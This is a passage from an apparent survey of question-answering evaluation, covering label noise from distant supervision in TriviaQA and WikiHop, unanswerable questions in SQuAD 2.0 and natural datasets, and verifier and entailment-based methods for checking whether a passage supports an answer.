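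Even a very high score on those documents would be hard to interpret, because language models remember many trivia answers. Zhou and colleagues also gave 500 TriviaQA questions to two small models without any documents. Llama-3-8B matched the reference answer on 338 and Qwen3-8B on 259. The questions came from a pool selected using Llama, which probably favours that model, but both results show that a model can often match the reference answer without a passage.

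A system can also get credit for unsupported answers while scoring far below 80%. Joshi and colleagues' results for BiDAF allow a rough check. BiDAF was wrong on about 60% of the Wikipedia questions, and when the researchers read 100 of these errors, they found that 19 were on questions that lacked evidence. If 20% of all the questions lacked evidence and BiDAF failed on every one, the count would have been about 33. Taken at face value, the lower count means that BiDAF matched the reference answer without evidence on about 9% of all questions, almost a quarter of its score.

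Because the counts are inconsistent, a more innocent explanation is possible. If only 11% of the questions lacked evidence, wrong answers to all of them would make up 18% of the errors, almost exactly the share the researchers found.

The web documents are more informative because the two versions of the audit result nearly agree there. BiDAF's exact match score was 49.5% on the verified test documents and 40.7% on the full test set. These scores imply that it matched the reference answer in about 9% to 14% of the cases that failed the audit. Sampling error could shift this estimate by ten points or more, and the annotator may have overlooked evidence in some of those cases. So BiDAF probably got some credit for unsupported answers, but it matched the reference answer far less often when the evidence was missing.

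### Other audits of the same assumption

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, used distant supervision to build WikiHop, a dataset whose questions are meant to require several documents. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and turned each into a question by hiding its last part. For example, they hid "India" in the fact that the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in India. A program then followed links from the subject's Wikipedia article until it reached an article that mentioned the answer. Nobody checked whether the articles along the way implied the fact.

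The team examined 100 examples and found that the assumption failed in 20. In 12 of these, the answer did not follow from the documents, and in the other 8, Wikidata and Wikipedia disagreed, such as on a date of birth. In another 26 examples, the documents plausibly supported more than one candidate answer. In one, the question is which administrative entity West Suffolk belongs to, and both Suffolk and England fit. Some of these 26 would also fail a strict standard, because the documents do not establish which answer is wanted.

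Welbl and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether a fact followed from the linked documents that led to it, with three people judging each example. Where a majority agreed, the workers judged that the fact followed in 59.8% of cases, was likely in 14.2% and did not follow in 25.9%. Agreement between the workers was only 0.253, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the individual judgments are not very reliable.

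WikiHop's answers could also often be guessed without reading, because some documents tended to appear with the same answer. If an article about London was among the documents, for example, the answer was probably the United Kingdom. A simple program that used only these associations, and ignored both the question and the text, was right 74.6% of the time. Welbl and colleagues then removed the examples with the most predictable pairings, which cut the training set from about 528,000 examples to 44,000 and the program's accuracy to 36.7%. BiDAF, which used the text of the documents, reached 42.9% on the corrected dataset.

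People chose the passages in Natural Questions, but systems that search all of Wikipedia are often trained on other passages, which a program selects because they contain the answer's words. Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, examined 20 training questions for which at least one of the top three search results contained those words. For six of the questions (30%), the passages with the answer's words gave no evidence for it. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 54%.

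In one of their examples, the passage contains the reference answer but suggests a different one. The question is who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the reference answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The passage mentions that Mendeleev's work had been published, then describes how the English chemist John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups in 1864. Someone who had only this passage would more likely answer "Newlands" and score 0.

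In *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge whether retrieved passages contained enough evidence to answer a question. Labels based on the answer's words agreed with these judgments for 78% of the passages. Some of the other 22% supported the answer in different words, so not all of them lacked evidence. The judgments also came from a model instructed not to infer anything, and a human reader might have accepted more passages.

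### Checks in newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 check in some way that the text supports the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough of these checks. The team started with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 very difficult questions with answers but no documents. OpenAI's o3 model searched the web for pages supporting each clue in a question. The team dropped questions if this search failed or if they could not download a page, which left 1,005.

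Fourteen university students then marked the words in the documents that justified each clue. If a question described someone by five characteristics, the documents had to confirm all five, so a page about the founding of Salt Lake City would not have been enough for the Brigham Young question. A document could count as evidence without containing the answer's exact words. If a question asked how many publications an author had, a page listing seven would count even if the number 7 appeared nowhere.

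Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed. Questions failed most often because the documents from o3 were inadequate and the students could not find better ones after searching for at least 20 minutes. The work took more than 400 hours, about 24 minutes per question. When students checked samples of one another's work, they agreed over 80% of the time on average.

Another approach is to write the answer from the text. *LiveRAG* (2025) used a language model to generate 895 questions and answers from selected documents, with problematic items removed by hand. The paper warns that other documents may contain different valid answers, so a correct answer could be marked wrong.

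Human checks of other recent material have found fewer unsupported answers than the TriviaQA audit did. For *ragR* (2026), which presents a package for evaluating RAG systems, two people rated how much of each reference answer the retrieved context supported. Their average ratings in three experiments were 0.911, 0.958 and 0.983, where 1 means full support. The package's automatic rating in the third experiment was only 0.833, so an automatic audit would have greatly exaggerated the lack of support.

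*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long real-world conversations, used a separate model to check all 1,533 reference replies. The model disputed seven, and the researchers replaced two of those after reading the conversations. However, almost a fifth of the written reasons that accompanied the replies were wrong. These audits differ too much in materials and standards to compare directly with TriviaQA, but they suggest that a high rate of missing evidence is avoidable.

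People also disagree about what counts as support. In small pilots for *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, annotators judged whether the context supported each sentence of an answer. Even after the team simplified the categories, agreement between annotators was only 0.45 on a scale that corrects for chance. The team improved the procedure by adding a flow chart and a label for cases that are hard to determine. The TriviaQA audit had only one annotator, so it cannot show how much annotators would disagree.

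Researchers still use the older datasets and can easily forget how they were built. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (2025), a survey, found 87 question answering datasets that researchers had used to test RAG systems. *QE-RAG* (2025) lists TriviaQA among datasets that have been "manually annotated and reviewed", but people annotated and reviewed TriviaQA's documents for only the 2,331 questions in the audit.

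### Why the noise matters more in testing than in training

The main argument for distant supervision is that it can label datasets too large to check by hand. At 24 minutes per question, checking all of TriviaQA would take about 38,000 hours. Its questions are easier than BrowseComp's and would take less time, but checking them all would still be impractical for most research teams.

The method also lets researchers use questions written by people who never saw the documents, which makes keyword matching less effective. Joshi and colleagues found that 40% of the TriviaQA questions they examined required information from several sentences, more than three times the share in SQuAD.

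There is also evidence that models can learn from the noisy labels. In *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation*, Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) trained a system on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require two Wikipedia passages, without using its human evidence labels. The system searched for passages, treated those containing the answer's words as evidence, retrained on them and repeated the process. It found both human-labelled passages for 75.1% of the questions, compared with 75.3% and 73.6% for two systems trained on human labels. The test used passages that people had identified as evidence, so accidental mentions of the answer could not inflate the result.

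Zhao and colleagues had to filter out passages that contain the answer but don't support it. For example, a sentence stating only that the New York Yankees are a professional baseball team contains the answer to a question about which team played in the most World Series games. They therefore kept a passage only if their current question answering model extracted the correct answer from it. This should remove many accidental mentions, but it may not remove the Yankees sentence, which names only one team. A model that matches answer types could choose that team without any evidence.

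Asai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions and, at the same time, predict which passages contained evidence. When they replaced labels based on the answer's words with labels from a trained classifier, exact match on Natural Questions rose only from 47.3% to 47.9%. In a human check, the classifier was right about 95% of the time, so the small gain suggests that errors in the word-based labels did little harm. But exact match gives full credit to a matching answer even when the context does not support it, so it would not show whether the better labels had made the model's answers better supported.

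Training can tolerate wrong labels if they are fairly random, because passages that support their answers share features that a model can learn, while accidental mentions of the answer vary from one passage to the next. Errors in test labels do not cancel out this way, because each one rewards guessing over a justified abstention. Scoring by language model can have the same effect. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) instructs its judging model to mark a response as incorrect if it says it does not know.

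Passages that contain the answer's words but not the evidence matter more as systems improve. BiDAF scored 40% on TriviaQA, so it could improve a great deal by reading the documents better, but a system that already scores near 80% has little left to gain that way.

Welbl and colleagues concluded that researchers can train on distantly supervised data but should ideally test on examples that people have validated. The choice of test set can affect which method looks better, as it did for two of Clark and Gardner's remedies. The drawback is that validated sets are small. TriviaQA's verified Wikipedia test set has 584 questions, so a score near 45% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

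TriviaQA's verified set also contains only questions that the annotator could answer, so it does not penalize a model that never abstains. The annotator found several hundred other questions whose documents seemed to lack the evidence, which could have been used to test abstention.

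## Datasets that include unanswerable questions

If models learn to guess because every question has an answer in the context, the obvious remedy is to add questions that the context does not answer and give credit for abstaining on them. Rajpurkar and colleagues did this in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, which combines most of the questions from the original dataset, SQuAD 1.1, with 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs.

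### Writing questions that look answerable

Each new question had to be relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a model could recognise an unanswerable question by its lack of words shared with the paragraph. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning one of the type the question requires. Without one, a model could abstain whenever a "what company" question came with a paragraph that mentions no company. The first requirement counters keyword matching and the second counters type matching, the two parts of the heuristic that Weissenborn and colleagues had described.

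Crowdworkers read each paragraph and its existing questions, then wrote up to five more questions that the paragraph could not answer. One paragraph, about American wildlife law, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

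Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the new questions and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | Share | Paragraph | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 21% | Gives the sea level projection in the Third Assessment Report | What did the fourth report project? |
| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread | Whose extinction led to the rainforest's decline? |
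| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | What did BSkyB give away unconditionally? |
| Negation | 9% | Hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | Which functions have they never outsourced? |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and held the city | After which battle did they leave for good? |
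| Other | 24% | Researchers concluded that *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | Who discovered *Y. pestis*? |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

The last row means that about 7% of the "unanswerable" labels are wrong, although with a sample of 100 the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

Other teams adopted the approach, and *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) mentions versions in French and Vietnamese.

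### Scores, and when abstaining pays

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three models, and the best was Clark and Gardner's reader with a no-answer option and ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations. The same architecture had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, and the gap between people and the model grew from 5.4 points to 23.2. When models answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the worker had planted, and the same was true of people's errors.

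Unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier for models than the human-written ones in SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD 2.0 researchers paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and separately edited questions using Jia and Liang's rules for replacing names and substituting antonyms. The best F1 was 83.0 on the paired questions and 89.6 on the edited ones, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. The paired paragraphs were often barely relevant, which explains why models could reject them. But a failed search can also return irrelevant paragraphs, so harder questions are not necessarily more realistic.

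For comparison, a system that always abstains would score 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable. A system that never abstains scores zero on those questions. If it scores 85.8 on the other 4,530, its total is 0.511 × 85.8, or about 43.9.

| System | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Best model tested in 2018 | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 48.9 |
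| Never abstains, 85.8 on answerable questions | 85.8 | 43.9 |

Saying nothing at all now beats a good reader that always answers. Even a perfect reader that never abstained would score only 51.1.

The new rule changes the incentive for each question as well. Let q be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and let a be the F1 that the system can expect from its best span if the question does have an answer. Abstaining earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is q. Answering earns a with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is (1 − q)a. Abstaining pays when

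q > (1 − q)a, which is the same as q > a / (1 + a)

For a system with an expected score of 0.858 on answerable questions, the threshold is 0.858 / 1.858, or about 0.46. For a system that is unlikely to pick the right span and has an expected score of only 0.15, the threshold is about 0.13. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 is answerable, so q is always 0 and abstaining never raises the expected score.

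These datasets still reward some guessing. A wrong answer and a needless abstention both score 0, even though many users would consider the wrong answer worse. A system that is sure an answer exists but cannot tell which span it is therefore gains by guessing.

The best threshold also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up a third of the training set but about half of the development and test sets. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 0.40 probability that a question is unanswerable, or odds of 2 to 3, given the proportion in the training set. With the proportion in the development set, the odds double to 4 to 3, and the probability rises to 0.57. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore chose each model's threshold on the development set, which worked slightly better than taking the most probable output. A threshold chosen this way would be wrong for a search engine that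 returns a passage without the answer one time in ten.

### Adding a verifier

The first models for SQuAD 2.0 made the no-answer option compete with the spans in a single softmax. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, saw two problems with this. The model never went back to check the answer it had chosen, and because all the probabilities add up to 1, overconfidence in a span automatically lowered the probability of no answer. Their system works in three steps:

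1. A reader extracts a candidate answer for every question, and separately estimates the probability that the passage has no answer. To make it produce candidates even for unanswerable questions, the team trained it on the planted wrong answers as if they were correct.
2. A verifier receives the question, the candidate and only the sentence that contains the candidate. It makes its own estimate of the probability that there is no answer.
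3. The system averages the two estimates and abstains if the result is above a threshold.

The team limited the verifier to one sentence because the decisive mismatch is usually between a few words in the passage and a few in the question, such as "spread" and "decline" in the rainforest example. On the development set, the verifier raised F1 from 69.1 to 71.5 for a reader without ELMo and from 73.7 to 74.8 for one with it. The full system scored 74.2 on the test set in August 2018, eight points above the best model in the original article.

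The verifier helped mainly by reducing needless abstentions. When it was added to the system without ELMo, these fell from 17.0% of all questions to 11.3%, while answers to unanswerable questions rose from 10.2% to 11.8%. Some of this shift may come from the threshold, which the team set to maximise F1. Overall, the verifier made the system better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but the improvement led to more answers rather than more abstentions.

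Hu and colleagues also read 50 unanswerable questions that their best system had wrongly answered. None involved negation, which makes up 9% of the dataset, and only 8% involved antonyms, which make up 20%. Impossible conditions accounted for 14% of the errors, compared with 4% of the dataset, and the "other" type for 32%, compared with 24%. The system handled mismatches that depend on a single word fairly well. It did worse when the passage was about the right subject but lacked the information, as the *Good Place* passage does.

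Larger gains came from language models pretrained on large amounts of text. BERT reached a test F1 of 84.8, and its successors RoBERTa and ALBERT reached 89.8 and 90.9. *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2021) added a verifier to such models. Its system, Retro-Reader, uses two copies of a pretrained model. One only scores whether the passage answers the question. The other predicts the answer and also scores whether there is one, and the system compares a weighted sum of the two scores with a threshold.

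This raised the development F1 from 90.2 to 90.9 with ALBERT and from 90.6 to 91.3 with ELECTRA, another pretrained model. Combining two ordinary ALBERT models gave 90.6, so more than half of the ALBERT gain may come from having a second model rather than from verification. By this stage a better verifier added less than a point, while better pretraining had added more than fifteen.

Systems quickly overtook the human scores. According to Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I*, the first model with an exact match score above 87 appeared in March 2019, nine months after the researchers published a human score of 86.8. Retro-Reader with ELECTRA reached an F1 of 92.1 in April 2020, and Stanford University's leaderboard shows a top score of 93.2 from June 2021.

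The human score is a modest standard. Crowdworkers were asked to spend a minute on each question, and an average of 4.8 answers per question were combined by majority vote. The wrong labels also make high scores harder to interpret. With ALBERT, Retro-Reader abstained on 92.4% of the development set questions labeled unanswerable. If 7% of those questions do have answers, a perfect reader would abstain on about 93%, so the dataset could measure almost no further improvement in abstention.

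### Whether the models learned to check support

A model could recognize SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by checking whether the paragraph supports an answer, or by learning how crowdworkers write such questions. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) looked for signs that models do the second. They trained a BERT model on each of five datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and a version of NewsQA with its unanswerable questions restored, and tested every model on all five.

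The researchers measured what share of each question's words also appeared in the context. When this overlap was high, more of the models found the answer to answerable questions, but fewer recognised that unanswerable questions had no answer. Keyword matching would produce both patterns. The second pattern alone would be weak evidence of keyword matching, because unanswerable questions with high overlap may also be harder for a careful reader.

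Sen and Saffari then removed words from the questions. The SQuAD 2.0 model had an F1 of 75.6 with the full question and 49.5 with no question. For this dataset, abstention explains the second score better than their interpretation, which was that models can find correct answers without the question. Unanswerable questions make up 50.1% of the development set, so a model that always abstained when the question was empty, which is the right response, would score 50.1.

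When the model was given only the first word of each question, such as "Who" or "When", its score fell to 22.8, far below what constant abstention would earn. Even if every point came from unanswerable questions, the model abstained on at most 46% of them, so it extracted an answer for more than half of the questions that had none. A model that selected a span of the right type would behave this way.

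Another test added "not" or "never" to every question. Four of the models largely ignored the change and kept between 48% and 94% of their usual scores when Sen and Saffari marked them against the original answers. The SQuAD 2.0 model gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, but it could have learned to abstain whenever it saw a negation word, without understanding the question. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, compared with at most 48% in the other datasets. Crowdworkers asked to write many unanswerable questions had apparently found negation a convenient way to do it.

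If the models had learned a general skill, they should also abstain on simpler unanswerable questions from another source. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) tests this with questions built from a collection of sentences annotated with events. Each context is one sentence, and each question asks where or when something happened. In the harder unanswerable questions, the sentence contains a place or time that belongs to something else. For example, the sentence says that a woman went to Mexico after losing her seat in an election, and the question asks where the loss took place. The easier ones have no such distractor. For example, the sentence says that a man was arrested for his crimes, and the question asks when.

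Researchers trained a large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0 and compared it with two versions first trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. One version learned MNLI's three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral). A pair is neutral when the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The other version learned only to separate contradictions from the rest.

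| F1 on | SQuAD 2.0 only | With three-label MNLI | With two-label MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| New test, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| New test, unanswerable with a distractor | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| New test, unanswerable without a distractor | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |

The first model abstained on 78% of SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions. On the new ones, it abstained only 21% of the time when there was a distractor and 28% when there was none. The 28% is surprising, because even a model that only matches answer types should abstain when a sentence contains no time. One possible reason is that every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 is supposed to come with a plausible wrong answer, which makes the dataset difficult but leaves few training examples where the passage contains no answer of the right type.

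The three models score within two points of each other on SQuAD 2.0, but their scores on the easier unanswerable questions range from 28.5 to 75.6. A good score on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain elsewhere. The neutral label seems to matter, since the model that never learned it did much worse on both kinds of unanswerable question. Some of the questions are awkwardly phrased ("Where is the loss?"), which may have lowered all the scores, but this cannot explain such large differences between models that were given the same questions.

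### Unanswerable questions that arise naturally

SQuAD 2.0's workers wrote unanswerable questions on purpose, but questions from people who want an answer go unanswered for other reasons. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, studied 800 such questions. Of these, 450 came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search engine queries, and 350 came from TyDi QA, a dataset of questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote because they wanted to know the answer. The original annotators had unanimously found no answer to any of the 800 on the accompanying Wikipedia pages. Asai and Choi's team searched the web for answers and sorted the questions into six categories.

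| Why the question has no answer | Example from Natural Questions | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question paired with the wrong page | When season 2 of *This Is Us* comes out on DVD | 25% | 50–74% |
| The answer needs a longer explanation | How two breeds of mountain dog differ | 20% | 0–11% |
| The answer needs several passages | How many Indian states have an international border | 6% | 0–32% |
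| The question is ill-formed or too vague | The name of a band followed by an album title | 38% | 2–14% |
| The question has a false premise | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 | 3% | 0–6% |
| The annotators missed the answer | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* | 8% | 1–18% |

Few of these cases resemble the SQuAD 2.0 questions that use altered names and antonyms. More than a third of the Natural Questions cases have no clear question to answer, and in TyDi QA the usual problem is that the question was paired with a poorly chosen page. Many of the factual questions have answers elsewhere. Of the answers found for Natural Questions cases, about three quarters were on websites outside Wikipedia and a fifth were on a different Wikipedia page.

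Asai and Choi also measured how well models can predict whether a question has an answer, first from the question alone and then with the context. The figures below are percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Always the more common label | Question alone | Question and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

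This comparison is partly favorable to SQuAD 2.0. A model that sees only the question beats chance by 13 points, so the wording does contain clues about whether a question is answerable. But the context adds another 31 points, compared with about 10 in the natural datasets, so success on SQuAD 2.0 depends far more on comparing the question with the text. In Natural Questions, a model can often detect from the question alone that it is vague or asks for something like a top-ten list, which annotators seldom find in one paragraph.

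The natural task is still harder overall because the context is a whole Wikipedia page, averaging 131 paragraphs in Natural Questions, and the labels are less certain. Two Natural Questions annotators agree only 78.9% of the time on whether a page answers a question. The main weakness of ETC, a strong model, was deciding when to abstain. When Asai and Choi told it which kind of answer each question had, if any, its F1 for choosing the right paragraph rose from 75.8 to 84.6, above the 73.4 of a single human annotator.

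The model was wrong about 7% of the ill-formed questions but 24% of the factual questions paired with the wrong page. One of these factual questions asked who sang "Angel of My Life", but the page was about a different song, Billy Joel's "My Life", and the model answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence. A search for passages can easily return a similar but wrong page like this, so the wrong-page questions, which models handle worse, are probably more important for RAG than the ill-formed ones. The error rate was 49% for questions whose answer the annotators had missed, partly because the model sometimes found the right answer and was marked wrong.

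Questions about specialised documents can be unanswerable for further reasons. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) collected 1,750 questions about 35 mobile apps from crowdworkers who had seen each app's description but not its privacy policy. Legal experts then looked for answers in the policies and examined the 573 questions that had none. About 4% were incomprehensible. Of the rest, half were questions that a privacy policy could be expected to answer. A third concerned privacy but fell outside the scope of a policy, such as whether the app had ever suffered a breach. The other 17% had nothing to do with privacy, such as how much storage space the app needs.

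Of the questions within a policy's scope, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Nearly all the rest were clear questions that other companies' policies answer but the policy in question does not. Multiplying the shares gives about 180 such questions, or 31% of the total. For these, it is useful to know that the policy gives no answer. Someone who asks whether an app sells personal data would want to know that its policy never mentions this, while someone who asks about storage space only needs to look elsewhere. SQuAD 2.0 scores abstaining on either question the same way, but Ravichander and colleagues argue that systems should treat the two cases differently.

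### Whether the context covers every part of the question

Chen and colleagues object that work on unanswerable questions does not address whether a context covers all aspects of a question. They add that unanswerable questions may make no sense in their context, and that adversarial examples like Jia and Liang's test only for particular kinds of mismatch, such as a changed modifier.

The objection is somewhat too strong for SQuAD 2.0, because many of its questions are unanswerable due to a single detail. The Battle of Olustee satisfies everything in the Jacksonville question except "for good", so a model has to take those two words into account to abstain correctly. A model that does this has learned something about checking an answer against every part of the question.

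But SQuAD 2.0 tests this only where the planted answer is wrong. In the *Good Place* passage, the answer is correct but unsupported. SQuAD 2.0 contains few such cases among either its answerable or its unanswerable questions, since people wrote the answerable ones while reading the paragraph. Chen and colleagues examined 100 errors that their verifier made on SQuAD 2.0 and found only 2 in which it rejected a correct answer because the context did not support it. Training on this dataset therefore gives a model almost no examples of correct answers that lack support.

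Natural Questions has more of these cases, but it labels some of them as answerable, including the question about *The Good Place*. Training then rewards the model for answering them, and the dataset's thousands of unanswerable questions don't correct this.

Chakravarti and Sil (2021), in *Towards Confident Machine Reading Comprehension*, give an example from Natural Questions of a model ignoring part of a question. The question asks what government structure the Aztec and the Inca had in common. The context describes only the Inca Empire and lists its government as an absolute monarchy. A model based on ALBERT answered "absolute monarchy" with a confidence score of 0.94. A second model, trained to predict when the first would be wrong, lowered the score to 0.41.

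## Checking an answer by testing whether the passage entails it

In the Aztec and Inca example, the model ignored one of the question's conditions. Joining the question and the answer into one statement before checking it against the passage makes a condition harder to ignore. Here the statement would be "The government structure shared by the Aztec and the Inca was absolute monarchy," which a passage about the Inca alone does not entail. Chen and colleagues built a verifier on this idea, and their claim about datasets came largely from studying its errors.

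### Entailment checks before 2021

Harabagiu and Hickl had applied this idea 15 years earlier in *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2006), where they added an entailment test to a system that searched a large document collection. One question was what Peter Minuit bought for the equivalent of $24. The top-ranked passage described how Minuit gave some locals beads and cloth and left with "the whole island", but it did not name the island. The sixth-ranked passage reported that he bought Manhattan. The entailment test removed the top-ranked passage and moved the sixth to the top.

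Their test compared the question directly with each candidate. It aligned words and phrases in the two texts, looked for paraphrases on the web, and passed features such as antonyms to a simple classifier. When the required type of answer was known, the system's accuracy was 32.0% without the test, 44.1% when the test filtered and reordered the answers, and 52.4% when the test ranked passages before the system extracted answers. A combination of methods reached 53.9%. These figures measure whether the answers were correct, not whether the passages supported them. The training examples for this task also came from answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect.

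A competition for such tests soon set a stricter standard. The Spanish university UNED first ran the *Answer Validation Exercise* in 2006. Each system received a question, an answer and a supporting text, and the system had to reject the answer if it was wrong or if the text gave too little evidence for it. Under this standard, "Ted Danson" would count as unsupported. In the first year, the organisers wrote a pattern for each question, such as "Atlantis is" followed by the answer, and a program filled in the answers. The correct labels came from people who had assessed the answers of real systems.

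Chen and colleagues also mention a 2013 attempt that used similar steps. It worked poorly, possibly because the entailment systems of the time were weak. By 2021, pretrained language models had made each step much more reliable.

### From question and answer to premise and hypothesis

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. Chen and colleagues convert a question answering system's question, answer and passage into this form in four steps. One of their examples, from Natural Questions, asks who wrote *The Art of War*.

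1. An extractive reader proposes an answer. Here it selects "Sun Tzu".
2. A question converter joins the question and the answer into a statement, which becomes the hypothesis: "Sun Tzu was the author of the art of war."
3. A second model, the decontextualizer, rewrites the sentence containing the answer so that it makes sense alone. This becomes the premise. The original sentence attributes "the work" to Sun Tzu, and the title appears only in the sentence before it, so the model should replace "the work" with *The Art of War*.
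4. An NLI model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.

In this example the third step failed when the decontextualizer left "the work" unchanged. The premise therefore did not identify the book, and the NLI model rejected a supported answer. In the *Good Place* example the rewriting succeeded, and the NLI model rejected "Ted Danson" because the premise did not present Michael as the bad guy.

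The question converter is a three-billion-parameter version of T5, Google's text-generation model. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Demszky, Guu and Liang, 2018) supplied its training data. Crowdworkers had turned question-answer pairs into statements without seeing the passage, so that no information from the passage could enter the hypothesis. Earlier programs used grammatical rules and made errors such as "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958". The rules also failed on unusual word order. For the query "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", they replaced "who" with the answer, while the T5 model correctly put the answer at the end.

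The decontextualizer is another T5 model of the same size. Chen and colleagues trained it on data from *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021). Under that paper's definition, the new sentence must make sense without context and be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence in its context. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" becomes a sentence about the Croatia national football team's best result in the FIFA World Cup. Annotators made such edits to about 60% of the Wikipedia sentences in the training data. Another 31% already made sense alone, and 9% were too difficult to rewrite with small changes.

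Choi and colleagues found that encyclopedia text was much easier to rewrite than news or literature, and they excluded plot summaries because these often depend on the preceding story. The method may therefore work less well on the web pages in TriviaQA. Their definition also counts only the sentences before the one being rewritten as context, which contributed to some of the verifier's errors.

Chen and colleagues used a rewritten sentence as the premise instead of the whole passage, which kept it short enough for existing NLI models. Most NLI training data has very short premises. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) found that premises in MNLI averaged 22 words, compared with 271 for passages in RACE, a dataset of English exam questions. They argued that models trained on single sentences do not learn to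 combine information across a text, and they converted question answering datasets into NLI data with long premises. A short premise also makes the verdict easier for people to check, because they read one sentence instead of a whole Wikipedia page.

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still describes the same conversion as a way to check answers against a document, although the earlier models have been replaced.

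### How the training pairs get their labels

Chen and colleagues started with RoBERTa and trained several NLI models on different data. They trained one only on MNLI and another on NQ-NLI, a set of 191,022 training pairs they created from Natural Questions. To build it, they ran the reader on the training questions and passed each predicted answer through the conversion steps. They labelled a pair "entailed" if the answer was correct according to the dataset and "not entailed" otherwise. They also trained a model on NQ-NLI mixed with an equal number of MNLI pairs, merging MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailed".

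Nobody checked whether the premises in NQ-NLI entail the hypotheses. Demszky and colleagues had stated the underlying rule that if an answer is correct, the passage entails the corresponding statement. This rule fails whenever a passage contains a correct answer without supporting it. A training pair like the one about Ted Danson would be labelled "entailed", even though the verifier is meant to reject such answers.

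Shortening the premise introduces another kind of wrong label. Demszky and colleagues applied the rule to whole passages, but an NQ-NLI premise is a single sentence. If the evidence is in a different sentence, the label is still "entailed" even though the premise lacks that evidence. A supported answer can also be wrongly labeled "not entailed" because its wording differs from the reference answer.

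The NLI model therefore learns partly to recognise support and partly to predict which answers the dataset accepts. The MNLI pairs counteract this somewhat because people labelled them by comparing the two sentences. Hu and colleagues could not easily mix data in this way because their verifier compared a sentence with a question and an answer, a format that ordinary NLI datasets lack.

### Rejecting answers to unanswerable questions

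Chen and colleagues first used SQuAD 2.0 to test the model trained only on MNLI. It rejected 78.5% of the answers that the reader proposed for unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the reference answers for answerable ones.

In one example, the question asks which naval base fell to the Normans. The passage describes Dyrrachium as an important naval base that "fell again to Byzantine hands", and the reader answered "Dyrrachium". The resulting hypothesis is that Dyrrachium fell to the Normans. The premise does not support this, so the NLI model rejected it.

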